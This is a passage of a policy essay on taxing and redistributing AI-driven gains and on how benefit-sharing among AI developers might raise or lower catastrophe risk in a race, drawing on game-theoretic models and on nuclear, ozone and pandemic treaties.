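The most that labour taxes can raise depends on α, the share of income that goes to capital, and ε, which measures how strongly people cut their working hours when a tax reduces their pay. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, labour taxes can raise at most 46% of output. If capital receives 90%, the limit is under 10%. All American taxes now raise about 25% of GDP. By the time capital received 90% of income, the economy might be so much larger that labour taxes still raised as many dollars as before, but those dollars would buy a smaller share of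 output, and inequality would probably be greater.

Smaller changes could strain public budgets sooner. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for most health care and education. In its main scenario, automation increases output by 12%, but government deficits rise by nearly one percentage point of output. Tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy, while demand for public services keeps pace with it. In Slovakia and Greece, where labour taxes far exceed capital taxes, deficits grow over three times as much as in the Netherlands and Luxembourg, where the gap is smaller.

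Governments could avoid the problem by spending less of the gain on the public. Keeping public services at their present level would cut deficits by 1.5 points, while letting them grow by 7.3%, instead of the 11.3% that people would want, would leave deficits unchanged. Raising benefits only in line with prices or wages would more than cover the gap in every scenario Bastani and colleagues consider. But people who live on benefits would then fall further behind everyone else, so a government could balance its budget and still fail at its distributive aim.

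Tax reform can be slow. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares the possible effect of AI with the changes that led to the welfare state, the modern income tax and value added tax, and notes that governments sometimes responded late. The right policy may also change as AI improves. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) presents a model in which a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones, and suggests this could happen soon. A legislature that waits for clear evidence of this shift may act too late to help the people who switch first.

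### Taxing consumption and capital

Korinek and Lockwood mainly propose relying more on consumption taxes. (Brookings, which published the paper, discloses that Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and that the company had no input.) A constant 25% tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth. The owner of an AI company pays the tax when she spends her fortune, even if she has no salary. Because the tax rate is the same whether she spends now or later, it does not discourage her from investing. Replacing all existing American taxes would require a rate of about 37.5%.

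Consumption taxes usually take a larger share of income from poor people, who spend more of what they earn, but how the government uses the revenue can reverse this. In the model from *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a consumption tax reduces income inequality if it pays for a basic income, but not if it pays for investment or AI subsidies. Suppose one person spends $20,000 a year and another spends $200,000. A 20% tax collects $4,000 from the first and $40,000 from the second. If the government divides the total equally, each receives $22,000, so the poorer person has a net gain of $18,000.

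Taxes on capital reach owners more directly but can discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the return that investors need from anything they earn above it, which economists call *rent*. If investors would build a data centre for an 8% return and it earns 30%, the government could in principle tax the extra 22 points heavily and the data centre would still be worth building. In practice, a high return may be the reward for taking a risk on which most investors lost money, and a tax authority would find it hard to tell luck from market power.

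They apply the same reasoning to taxes aimed at AI. A tax on computing hardware or robots makes production more expensive, so they would mostly keep it for a distant future in which AI systems use much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. They prefer a tax on AI services, provided it covers only final customers and exempts businesses. Governments could collect it through existing sales or value-added taxes.

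If AI did nearly all the work, redistribution would discourage little work whether a government used taxes or legal rules, but a redistributive safety rule would still distort safety. Separation would therefore become more attractive, as long as the government could collect some other tax. The case for taxing all goods equally would weaken, because it depends largely on taxes discouraging work. Governments might then have good reason to tax some goods more than others, for example to make up for goods on which people can easily evade tax.

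### The Windfall Clause and transfer funds

The *Windfall Clause*, a profit-sharing promise that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, does not need a tax authority. An AI company that promised to give away 20% of any yearly profit above $500 billion would owe nothing in an ordinary year, but $20 billion in a year when it earned $600 billion.

Making the promise costs the company little and should not discourage ordinary investment, because the company pays only after exceptional success. Korinek and Lockwood group such clauses with other policies that governments and companies could adopt before AI transforms the economy. They see them as a kind of insurance, since the payments are small if AI disappoints and large if it takes over much of the economy, which is also when labour taxes would be failing. The money could go to people in any country.

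But the clause is voluntary, so the companies most likely to sign it may be those that already intended to share. A signatory could reduce its reported profits by moving them to an affiliate. Huang and Manning also worry that a signatory might become too powerful to be held to its promise, and this worry is hard to answer. Someone must also decide who receives the money. These problems have clearer answers with a tax-financed fund, because a legislature can compel payment and vote on how to spend the proceeds. But a legislature can also cut the fund in any budget, while a company's promise would remain in place. Tax revenue could pay for regular transfers, and any windfall could add to them.

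However it funds the transfers, the government has to decide whether to require recipients to work. Korinek and Lockwood report that a work requirement makes sense only if work has benefits that people do not take into account when deciding whether to work, such as social contact or political stability. Otherwise, people are better off choosing for themselves.

### The objection that redistribution would slow growth

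Some critics think all these plans come too early. City Journal's *AI Policy Should Focus on Diffusion, Not Redistribution* responds to the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, a group founded by Democratic strategists and former officials who want more redistribution. The article argues that the priority should be to spread AI through the economy, which requires data centres, energy and private investment. Higher taxes on capital could reduce all three and leave less to share. It cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could raise world GDP by about 7% over a decade.

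This is a serious objection to taxes on investment, and Korinek and Lockwood would accept much of it. It has less force against taxes on consumption or rents, which they favour partly because these discourage investment less. Faster growth also does not guarantee that most people gain. Suppose AI adds $700 billion to a country's income, and the poorer half of its people receives $50 billion of it. If a tax reduced the total gain to $600 billion but raised the poorer half's share to $200 billion, the poorer half would most likely be better off, even though the country's total income would be $100 billion lower.

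City Journal also mentions the damage from Chinese competition and concludes that governments need better ways to help people adapt, but it would secure growth before turning to distribution. The trade evidence is a reason to doubt that sequence, because little compensation followed the gains from trade. A separate tax does at least let a legislature experiment. If the tax were found to be holding back investment, the legislature could lower the rate without changing the safety tests.

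### Collecting money from foreign owners

National taxes work less well for a country whose AI systems belong to foreigners. When Bastani and colleagues assume that the extra investment comes from abroad, deficits rise even if governments hold public services fixed. The profits go to owners who spend them elsewhere, so the country can't collect consumption tax on that spending. If countries tax capital income where the owner lives, it can't collect capital tax on the profits either.

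Such a country could still tax AI services that its residents buy, wherever the developer is based, but its residents would probably bear much of that tax through higher prices. It could not take a share of what an American company earns from customers in Europe, however much that company's success had hurt the country's workers. Kenya, for example, can tax a Kenyan firm's subscription to an AI model, but only the United States can decide to tax an American shareholder and send the money to Kenya.

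## Whether sharing AI's benefits raises or lowers the danger

A country that cannot tax the foreign owners of AI depends on what those owners and their governments choose to share. Sharing may well affect the risk of catastrophe, and could either raise or lower it. If it had no effect on that risk, a development agency could run it alone.

Sharing AI's benefits could lower the danger by leaving the losers of an AI race better off. Dennis and colleagues explain that the first company or country to deploy a new AI system may gain customers or geopolitical power, so competitors take more risk than is good for everyone. A state that could count on a share of the winner's gains might do better by cutting back its own AI programme than by gambling on coming first.

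Sharing could raise the danger by spreading technology. Someone might misuse a shared system, for instance to help make a biological weapon. Sharing might also help a developer that had fallen behind catch up enough to compete, which would put pressure on every developer to shorten its safety tests.

### Lowering the cost of losing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

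A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much the team loses if a rival wins safely. A team with an e of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In this model, lower enmity reduces the risk of disaster.

The following example uses invented numbers. Two equally capable teams can each be careful or cut corners. If both are careful, each wins half the time, and the winner's AI is safe with probability 0.9. The expected value for each team is

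0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − e) = 0.9 − 0.45e.

A team that cuts corners against a careful rival wins 70% of the time, but its AI is safe with probability 0.7. Its expected value is

0.7 × 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 × (1 − e) = 0.76 − 0.27e.

A team therefore does better by cutting corners only if e exceeds about 0.78. When e is 1, a team gets 0.49 by cutting corners and 0.45 by being careful, so it cuts corners, and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 24%. If a benefit-sharing agreement lowers e to 0.7, the team gets 0.571 by cutting corners and 0.585 by being careful, so it is careful.

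This calculation assumes that the rival is careful. If the rival cuts corners, the team's best choice may be different.

| Enmity | Careful, rival careful | Cuts corners, rival careful | Careful, rival cuts corners | Cuts corners, rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.450 | 0.490 | 0.270 | 0.350 |
| 0.7 | 0.585 | 0.571 | 0.417 | 0.455 |
| 0.4 | 0.720 | 0.652 | 0.564 | 0.560 |

When e is 0.7, each team does best by copying the other. Two careful teams will stay careful, but two teams that are already cutting corners will keep doing so, with a 30% chance of disaster. Being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does only when e is below about 0.43. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, also finds that racing and restraint can both be stable when the danger is moderate. Modest sharing might therefore make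 restraint possible but not be enough to bring it about. The teams would also need some way to check on each other, such as inspections.

### Who receives the money

A winner that gives money away has less left for itself, and its rivals may not care about the people who receive it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add both effects to the Armstrong model. Suppose every firm promises to donate a share τ of the prize if it wins. Let d measure how little the firms value the donations, so that d is 0 if they value donated money as much as their own and 1 if they consider it worthless. The firms then behave as if their enmity were

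e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

If d is 0.4 and the firms pledge half the prize, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. In the two-team example, that is low enough for a careful team to stay careful if its rival does. The firms would have to pledge about 69% of the prize to make care the better choice in every case.

If d is 1, however, enmity does not fall no matter how much the firms pledge. A fund that pays Kenyan farmers out of AI profits could do a great deal of good, but it would not reduce enmity between Google and OpenAI unless the people running those companies valued what the fund did. One payment may not achieve both safety and distributive aims, because the safety argument is for sharing with potential racers, while the distributive argument is usually for sharing with people in need.

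The formula may understate the safety effect of giving money away. In the model, a firm loses only its chance of benefiting from the prize if there is a disaster. A real company could also lose its existing business, so shrinking the prize might make it more careful even if it didn't care about the recipients.

Bova and colleagues would bring the pledge into force only if every competitor signed, so that no firm gave up part of its prize while its rivals kept theirs. In their model, firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, and they rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. But the firms also have to believe that the winner will pay.

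### How much of the danger comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of the danger comes from competition for a prize. The model follows three AI companies from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule designed to serve their joint interests, it would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

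The companies go faster in a race for two main reasons. The first is that arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the commercial prize, and the second is that each company bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Removing the first reason, so that the prize no longer depended on who arrived first, would eliminate more than 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk. Its share is smaller if the second reason is removed beforehand, and the average over both orders is 65%. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the 90% figure falls to 69% and the average to 44%.

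Gan presents the 18 months and the 75% as illustrations, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The percentages also depend on assumptions about the prize. Still, the model gives some reason to think that sharing the prize among the leading companies could matter more than asking them to be considerate. One company that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. The White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in this model, because its audits don't change how much each company can gain from speed.

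*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the winner's advantage falls from 1, where the winner takes everything, to 0.7, a mutual pause becomes stable at a lower level of perceived harm from catastrophe. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed.

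Unlike Armstrong and his co-authors, Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to be worse than the worst possible defeat. In the two-team example, if each team valued a disaster at −1 instead of 0, a team would not benefit from cutting corners against a careful rival even when e was 1. Fear of catastrophe can therefore partly replace sharing as a deterrent to cutting corners. This deterrent may fail if governments fear coming second even more. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state that thinks second place would be infinitely bad will dismantle safeguards to gain speed.

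### Helping a laggard catch up

Sharing technology can reduce enmity too, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. But it also changes who can compete, and in their model the harm from that change can outweigh the benefit.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, it chooses 0.5. If it then shares technology that halves its lead, its safety level falls to 0.25 if enmity is unchanged, but stays at 0.5 if sharing also halves enmity.

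Sharing can also bring in new competitors. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of

s = μ / (en),

up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the highest capability a team could have. Suppose μ is 0.5. Two teams with enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 0.25, so the risk of disaster is 75%. Sharing technology then halves enmity but allows three more teams to compete. The five teams choose a safety level of 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. If the same reduction in enmity had come from sharing money, without any new teams, the risk would have fallen to 50%. A model this simple cannot forecast actual risks, but it shows why the form of sharing matters.

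Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that helping a laggard catch up can either raise or lower the danger. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up, so helping it creates a new danger. But a fairly capable laggard that is very hostile to the leader may cut corners on safety because it has no better chance of winning. Helping it catch up lets it compete more safely, which lowers the shared risk.

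Another invented example illustrates both cases. A laggard can wait, in which case the leader wins safely and the laggard gets 1 − e. Or it can deploy its own system, which has a probability p of winning safely and a probability d of causing a disaster. (Here d no longer refers to donations.) Otherwise the leader still wins. Deploying is better for the laggard if

e > d / (p + d).

Before the leader shares its technology, the laggard has a 2% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so it deploys only if e is above 0.83. Afterwards, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning and a 3% chance of causing a disaster, so it deploys if e is above 0.2.

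| Enmity | Laggard's choice before sharing | Risk from the laggard | Laggard's choice after sharing | Risk from the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits | 0% | Waits | 0% |
| 0.6 | Waits | 0% | Deploys | 3% |
| 0.9 | Deploys | 10% | Deploys | 3% |

Sharing technology makes the moderately hostile laggard more dangerous and the very hostile one less so. If the very hostile laggard's original chance of winning had been only 0.5%, it would have waited, and sharing would have raised the risk then too. The example leaves out the leader's response, and a leader that saw its rival catching up might also take more risks.

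The models differ partly over whether a team that is behind can still win. When capabilities are public in the Armstrong model, the most capable team always wins, so a desperate team cannot win by gambling. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that the temptation to race is greatest when rivals are nearly equal. Some experimental evidence does support worrying about laggards, however. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. People playing a game have much less at stake than governments or companies, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show how large the effect would be in a real race.

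A government using this theory would need to know how hostile a rival was and how close it was to a usable system, and would probably be unsure of both. Since a mistake could start a race, the government should not offer technology to a potential competitor merely to reduce inequality between them.

Sharing everything immediately could have a different effect from helping one rival. In Gan's model, if every company immediately published its findings about AI capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish. The model also covers only the danger of companies losing control of AI, not the danger that a terrorist might use the published findings. It is therefore weak support for releasing today's most capable AI systems.

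Even sharing safety methods can increase the danger if it persuades someone to use a technology they had been avoiding. In the laggard example, suppose e is 0.7 and the laggard has not yet received any technology. It waits, because deploying would carry a 10% risk of disaster. If a new safety method cuts that risk to 4%, the laggard deploys, and the risk rises from zero to 4%. Stafford and colleagues call this *risk compensation*. It is most relevant where rivals are holding back, and better safety methods are more likely to help where rivals are already using their riskiest systems.

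### Comparing the forms of sharing

How dangerous it is to share something depends mainly on whether the recipient could get the same capability elsewhere and whether the provider can respond to misuse, so money is usually the safest thing to share. A recipient could spend it on AI development, but anyone with other income could do the same, and chip controls would still apply. Internet connections and ordinary devices are similarly low-risk. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and with applications that serve development goals.

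Most applications built for a single task are less risky to share. A system that advises farmers about crop disease, for example, gives them little help with weapons. But some narrow systems can still do harm, since a government could monitor its opponents with a system that analyses video. Other applications, such as tools that detect disease outbreaks or defend computer networks, could reduce danger for everyone. The United States already gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in space to prevent satellite collisions.

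Monitored online access to a general-purpose model is riskier because people can use it for many more things. But the provider can limit how much users modify the model, set stricter safeguards and close the accounts of people who break the rules. These measures don't stop all misuse, but they let the provider correct mistakes.

A recipient can use computing power to build a new model as well as run an existing one. Cloud computing is easier to supervise than chips in the recipient's own building. A cloud company could classify its customers' workloads to check whether anyone was training a high-risk model. It could also offer ready-made tools for building applications instead of direct control of the hardware. Chips that enforced limits on their own use would be easier to supervise, but Dennis and colleagues say such chips need substantial further research. Giving a few chips to a university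 is a minor concern, particularly if it lacks the data and specialists to train an advanced model, but giving a large cluster to a state that wants to compete at the frontier is a major one.

The riskiest form of sharing is publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities that nobody can get another way. The release cannot be undone, and it reaches people who could never have trained the model themselves. Detailed information about training methods is just as hard to take back, but people still need computing power and skill to use it.

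How much danger an open model adds depends on what is already available. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues described the best open models as relatively close in capability to the best closed ones. By then, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. Publishing another model of similar ability would have added little danger, though one well ahead of those already available could have added much more.

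The gap between open and closed models also determines how long a developer can delay public access to similar capabilities by keeping its weights private. If open models were six months behind, governments and software companies would have about six months to prepare before others could download something similar. That might be long enough to fix known software flaws but too short to stockpile medical equipment.

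It is clear that people can copy AI models, but the evidence on what the models can do is less clear. Dennis and colleagues thought AI could possibly help people develop weapons, including biological ones, but called the likelihood "contentious". A judgement from early 2025 is also a poor guide to models released since. A reviewer would have to test each new model and compare it with those already in circulation, because a fixed list of safe and unsafe models would soon be out of date.

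### What a safety body needs to review

Separation works well for the safest forms of sharing. A development agency can pay for internet connections or give cash to poor households without asking a safety body each time. The agency knows more about poverty than safety officials do, and involving them would only slow its work.

| Form of sharing | Danger it could add | What the provider can do later | Who should decide |
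|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, internet connections and devices | Recipients could buy AI resources | Stop further payments | Development agency |
| Applications for a single task | Misuse of a few sensitive tools | Withdraw an online service | Development agency, with safety review of sensitive tools |
| Monitored access to general models | Misuse that gets past safeguards | Restrict or end access | Development agency, under the safety body's conditions |
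| Cloud computing | Training or running dangerous models | Check and stop workloads | Safety body above a size threshold |
| Chips | The same, with less supervision | Refuse future supplies | Safety body above a lower threshold |
| Open weights and training methods | Permanent access for anyone | Very little | Safety body before release |

The safety body could set standard conditions for monitored access and let the development agency choose recipients. The agency might then subsidise an approved model for hundreds of clinics without a separate review of each clinic. It would need new approval only to offer a more capable model or remove a safeguard.

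A safety review of this kind does not require one body to handle both safety and distribution. The safety body can refuse an export or release, or set conditions on it, without deciding which country most deserves help. If it blocks a shipment of chips to a poor country, the development agency can offer money or cloud computing instead. The two bodies need to exchange information, since a development agency may not recognise that several small grants of computing power add up to enough for a dangerous training run.

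An agreement to share profits among frontier developers is harder to assign to a single agency. It only moves money, but its value for safety depends on how it affects the race between those developers. A treasury could collect and distribute the payments, while safety officials advised on which competitors to include and how large a share would change their behaviour. Competition authorities would also have an interest, because companies that share profits may have less reason to keep prices down.

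## What treaties that combined safety with aid or benefit sharing achieved

Models of how sharing might change the danger of an AI race rely on many invented numbers, but treaties offer evidence from practice. Governments have exchanged aid for safety commitments since the 1950s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promises help with nuclear energy to countries that give up nuclear weapons. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries pay poorer ones to stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Pandemic Agreement, which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in May 2025, would give countries that share samples of dangerous pathogens a claim on the vaccines that companies develop from them.

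### Nuclear energy for countries that give up the bomb

The nuclear bargain began with President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal of 1953. As Hymans (2011) recounts, the idea later entered the founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Article IV of the NPT. The treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Every other member promises not to acquire any and accepts inspections. Article IV recognises each member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and requires members that can help the others to do so.

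The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology, including in medicine and farming. It cannot punish a country that breaks the rules; its board can only refer the case to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Roberts writes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that it is unclear whether assistance, inspection or safety should take priority, and that conflict between these goals sometimes slows the adoption of better inspection tools.

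At first, the IAEA's technical help and its inspections were only loosely tied. Members came to the agency for technical help and found in the 1960s that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to talk about inspections just as much, according to a Toynbee Prize Foundation article (2024) on Roehrlich's history of the agency. Even then, a country could let inspectors into an imported reactor and keep them out of its other facilities. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) describes how exporters closed this gap. From 1978, the United States sold nuclear technology only to countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, adopted the same rule in 1992. American policymakers have since tried to go further. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012)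 discusses a "Gold Standard" for cooperation agreements, one of several proposals to limit the spread of plants that can make both reactor fuel and bomb material.

Aid did not always go to the countries with the best record on weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, but all three belong to the IAEA. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) used more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to test why suppliers offered help. He found very little support for the idea that they were following non-proliferation norms. If suppliers chose partners for other reasons, the prospect of aid gave countries a weaker reason to follow those norms.

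Member states pay for the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections mainly through compulsory dues, but for most of its technical cooperation through voluntary contributions. A country therefore has to accept inspections whether or not the help arrives. This may partly explain the complaint, noted by O'Keefe, that the agency delivered less than was promised. Countries got power reactors through separate deals with exporting countries, often on commercial terms.

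### Whether civilian aid spread weapons

A civilian nuclear programme can make a weapons programme easier. It trains physicists and engineers, and its reactors produce plutonium as a by-product. A plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for a bomb.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that countries with more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to later seek nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This was true even of help that suppliers usually consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof" and that the main suppliers should reconsider their willingness to give it.

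Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation, the most widely available form of nuclear assistance, which earlier research had left out. They found that countries were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if the agency had helped them with the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers producing and reprocessing reactor fuel. Because this result concerns fuel-cycle assistance, it is not a reason to stop helping hospitals with radiotherapy.

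Both findings could partly reflect what recipients already wanted. A government considering a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian nuclear help, so an agreement may be an early sign of its intentions rather than a cause of them. Statistical controls for wealth and security threats reduce this problem, but no data set records what leaders were privately considering.

Miller studied power reactors instead of agreements and reached a different conclusion. His data cover 1954 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. He recorded whether the country had a power reactor and whether it began pursuing nuclear weapons the following year, for example through a cabinet decision or work on technology with no civilian use.

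| Power reactors in the country | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| None operating | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| At least one operating | 0.17% | 592 |
| None operating or under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 |
| At least one operating or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |

Countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme, but the comparison reverses if reactors under construction are included. Miller then ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for differences such as industrial capacity, wealth and military rivalries. Nuclear energy was associated with lower odds of pursuing weapons in seven of them, but the effect was not clear enough to rule out chance in any model. In one of the other two, countries with an energy programme had 40% higher odds, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than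 seven.

Miller acknowledges that weapons programmes are too rare for precise estimates. His percentages imply only about 15 programme starts in the data set, one of them in a country with a working reactor. A second such case would have doubled the rate for those countries. The results are therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

The order of events also counts against the idea that having reactors leads countries to build bombs. Seventeen countries pursued weapons between 1954 and 2009, but only five had begun an energy programme first. Of those five, only Argentina already had a power reactor running, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. Another 28 countries had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued weapons. Among the countries that did pursue them, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, compared with three of the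 eight without. This comparison depends heavily on how North Korea is classified, since counting it as having an energy programme would widen the gap to five of ten against two of seven.

Miller thinks political pressure offsets the technical help that nuclear energy programmes give to weapons efforts. Power reactors are large, and foreign companies build and supply them, which gives intelligence agencies something to watch. Countries with energy programmes also have more to lose from sanctions. When he wrote, 31 countries had working programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In the 1970s, the United States blocked exports of the most sensitive technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or at least secured tighter safeguards. Countries that worked in secret were harder to stop. By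 the time the United States organised international action against North Korea in 1992, North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

The studies' findings may conflict less than they seem to. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They could have gained trained scientists without a large plant that foreigners could monitor and refuse to fuel. Teaching people how the technology works might therefore add much more to the risk of weapons proliferation than supplying a reactor that depends on foreign fuel. Hymans argues that civil cooperation may often even hamper developing countries' ability to build weapons.

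Even on the favourable reading, these treaties depend on enforcement. Miller wants the United States to improve its intelligence gathering and its capacity to impose costly sanctions, which would be unnecessary if the benefits alone made countries comply. Iran, an NPT member with a right to peaceful technology, began secret nuclear work in the late 1990s. According to Wasil and colleagues, an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then found Iran in breach of its obligations. Years of sanctions led to a deal in 2015, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted more inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran then gradually stopped complying. Either side can break a deal that links safety to benefits, and the inspectors had no way to make the United States, the stronger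 side, keep its commitments.

None of these studies measures whether Article IV persuaded countries to join the NPT, which is what supporters of linkage most need to know. Countries also joined because they had powerful allies to protect them or because they wanted their neighbours to renounce the bomb. The research supports the narrower claim that the form of assistance and the strength of inspection affect how dangerous the assistance is.

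### Paying poorer countries to protect the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. By 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, industrialised countries had used most of the world's CFCs, while many developing countries were only starting to buy refrigerators in large numbers. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to cut their use. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to help them. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Under a tightened timetable, rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with a few exceptions.

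This fund, the Multilateral Fund, pays the extra cost of complying. Suppose a refrigerator factory spends $5 million on equipment for a safer coolant, and the new equipment saves it $1 million. Once the fund approved the project, it could pay the remaining $4 million. The payment covers the switch to the safer coolant, not refrigerator production in general, and it doesn't increase the recipient's ability to make CFCs.

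The treaty also protects recipients if the money does not arrive. It recognises that developing countries' ability to comply depends on financial help and access to technology. A country that does not receive enough can notify the other parties, who must consider the problem before they start proceedings against it. Few of the AI proposals give recipients comparable protection. The Protocol also restricts trade in the controlled substances with countries outside the treaty, so staying out was a disadvantage from the start.

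Industrialised countries finance the Multilateral Fund, and the parties decide how much every three years. IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* reports that in 2023 they agreed on just under $1 billion, the largest amount up to then. For 2027–2029, an expert panel's estimates range from $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2026). The latest grants are mostly small, averaging a little over $1 million per country. In July 2026, the fund's executive committee approved $111.3 million for projects in 93 countries and two wider programmes (Multilateral Fund, *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2026).

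The treaty now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. Countries have phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels. The parties later extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced some of the older chemicals but warm the climate. The fund now helps developing countries reduce HFCs too, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 July 2026* (2026).

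Compliance has not been perfect. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Later research traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions then fell. Anyone with the right instruments could detect the breach from outside the country, without permission to inspect factories. In July 2026 the fund decided to pilot projects to improve this kind of monitoring.

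The parties have also begun to disagree about who should oversee compliance. IISD reports that a dispute over an Eastern European seat on the treaty's Implementation Committee held up their 2025 meeting. Two candidates were still competing for the seat the following July, and UNEP records a warning that holding a vote would mean the parties had failed to reach consensus for the first time in the treaty's 40 years.

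The fund probably helped bring developing countries in, since China and India joined soon after the parties agreed to create it. But trade restrictions gave them another reason to join, and chemical companies were developing replacements they wanted to sell. It also helped that people wanted cold food and insulation rather than CFCs themselves. Progress has been slower where no good substitute exists. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), the parties were still discussing the continued use of halon 1301, an ozone-depleting fire suppressant, in civil aircraft.

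### Pathogen samples in return for vaccines

Companies need samples of a new virus, or its genetic sequence, to develop tests and vaccines. A poor country that supplies the samples or sequence may have to wait while richer countries buy the first doses. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories because Indonesians could not afford the vaccines that might result. WHO's members responded in 2011 with an arrangement for pandemic influenza, under which companies that use the shared samples promise vaccines, money or other help.

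The Pandemic Agreement would extend this exchange to other pathogens. Countries would quickly share samples and sequence data. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them. They would donate at least half of that and make the rest available at affordable prices. Manufacturers would therefore bear much of the cost, although governments might pay some of it through higher prices.

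The details belong in an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, which negotiators had not finished when they adopted the main text. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready, and 60 of them must ratify it before it takes effect.

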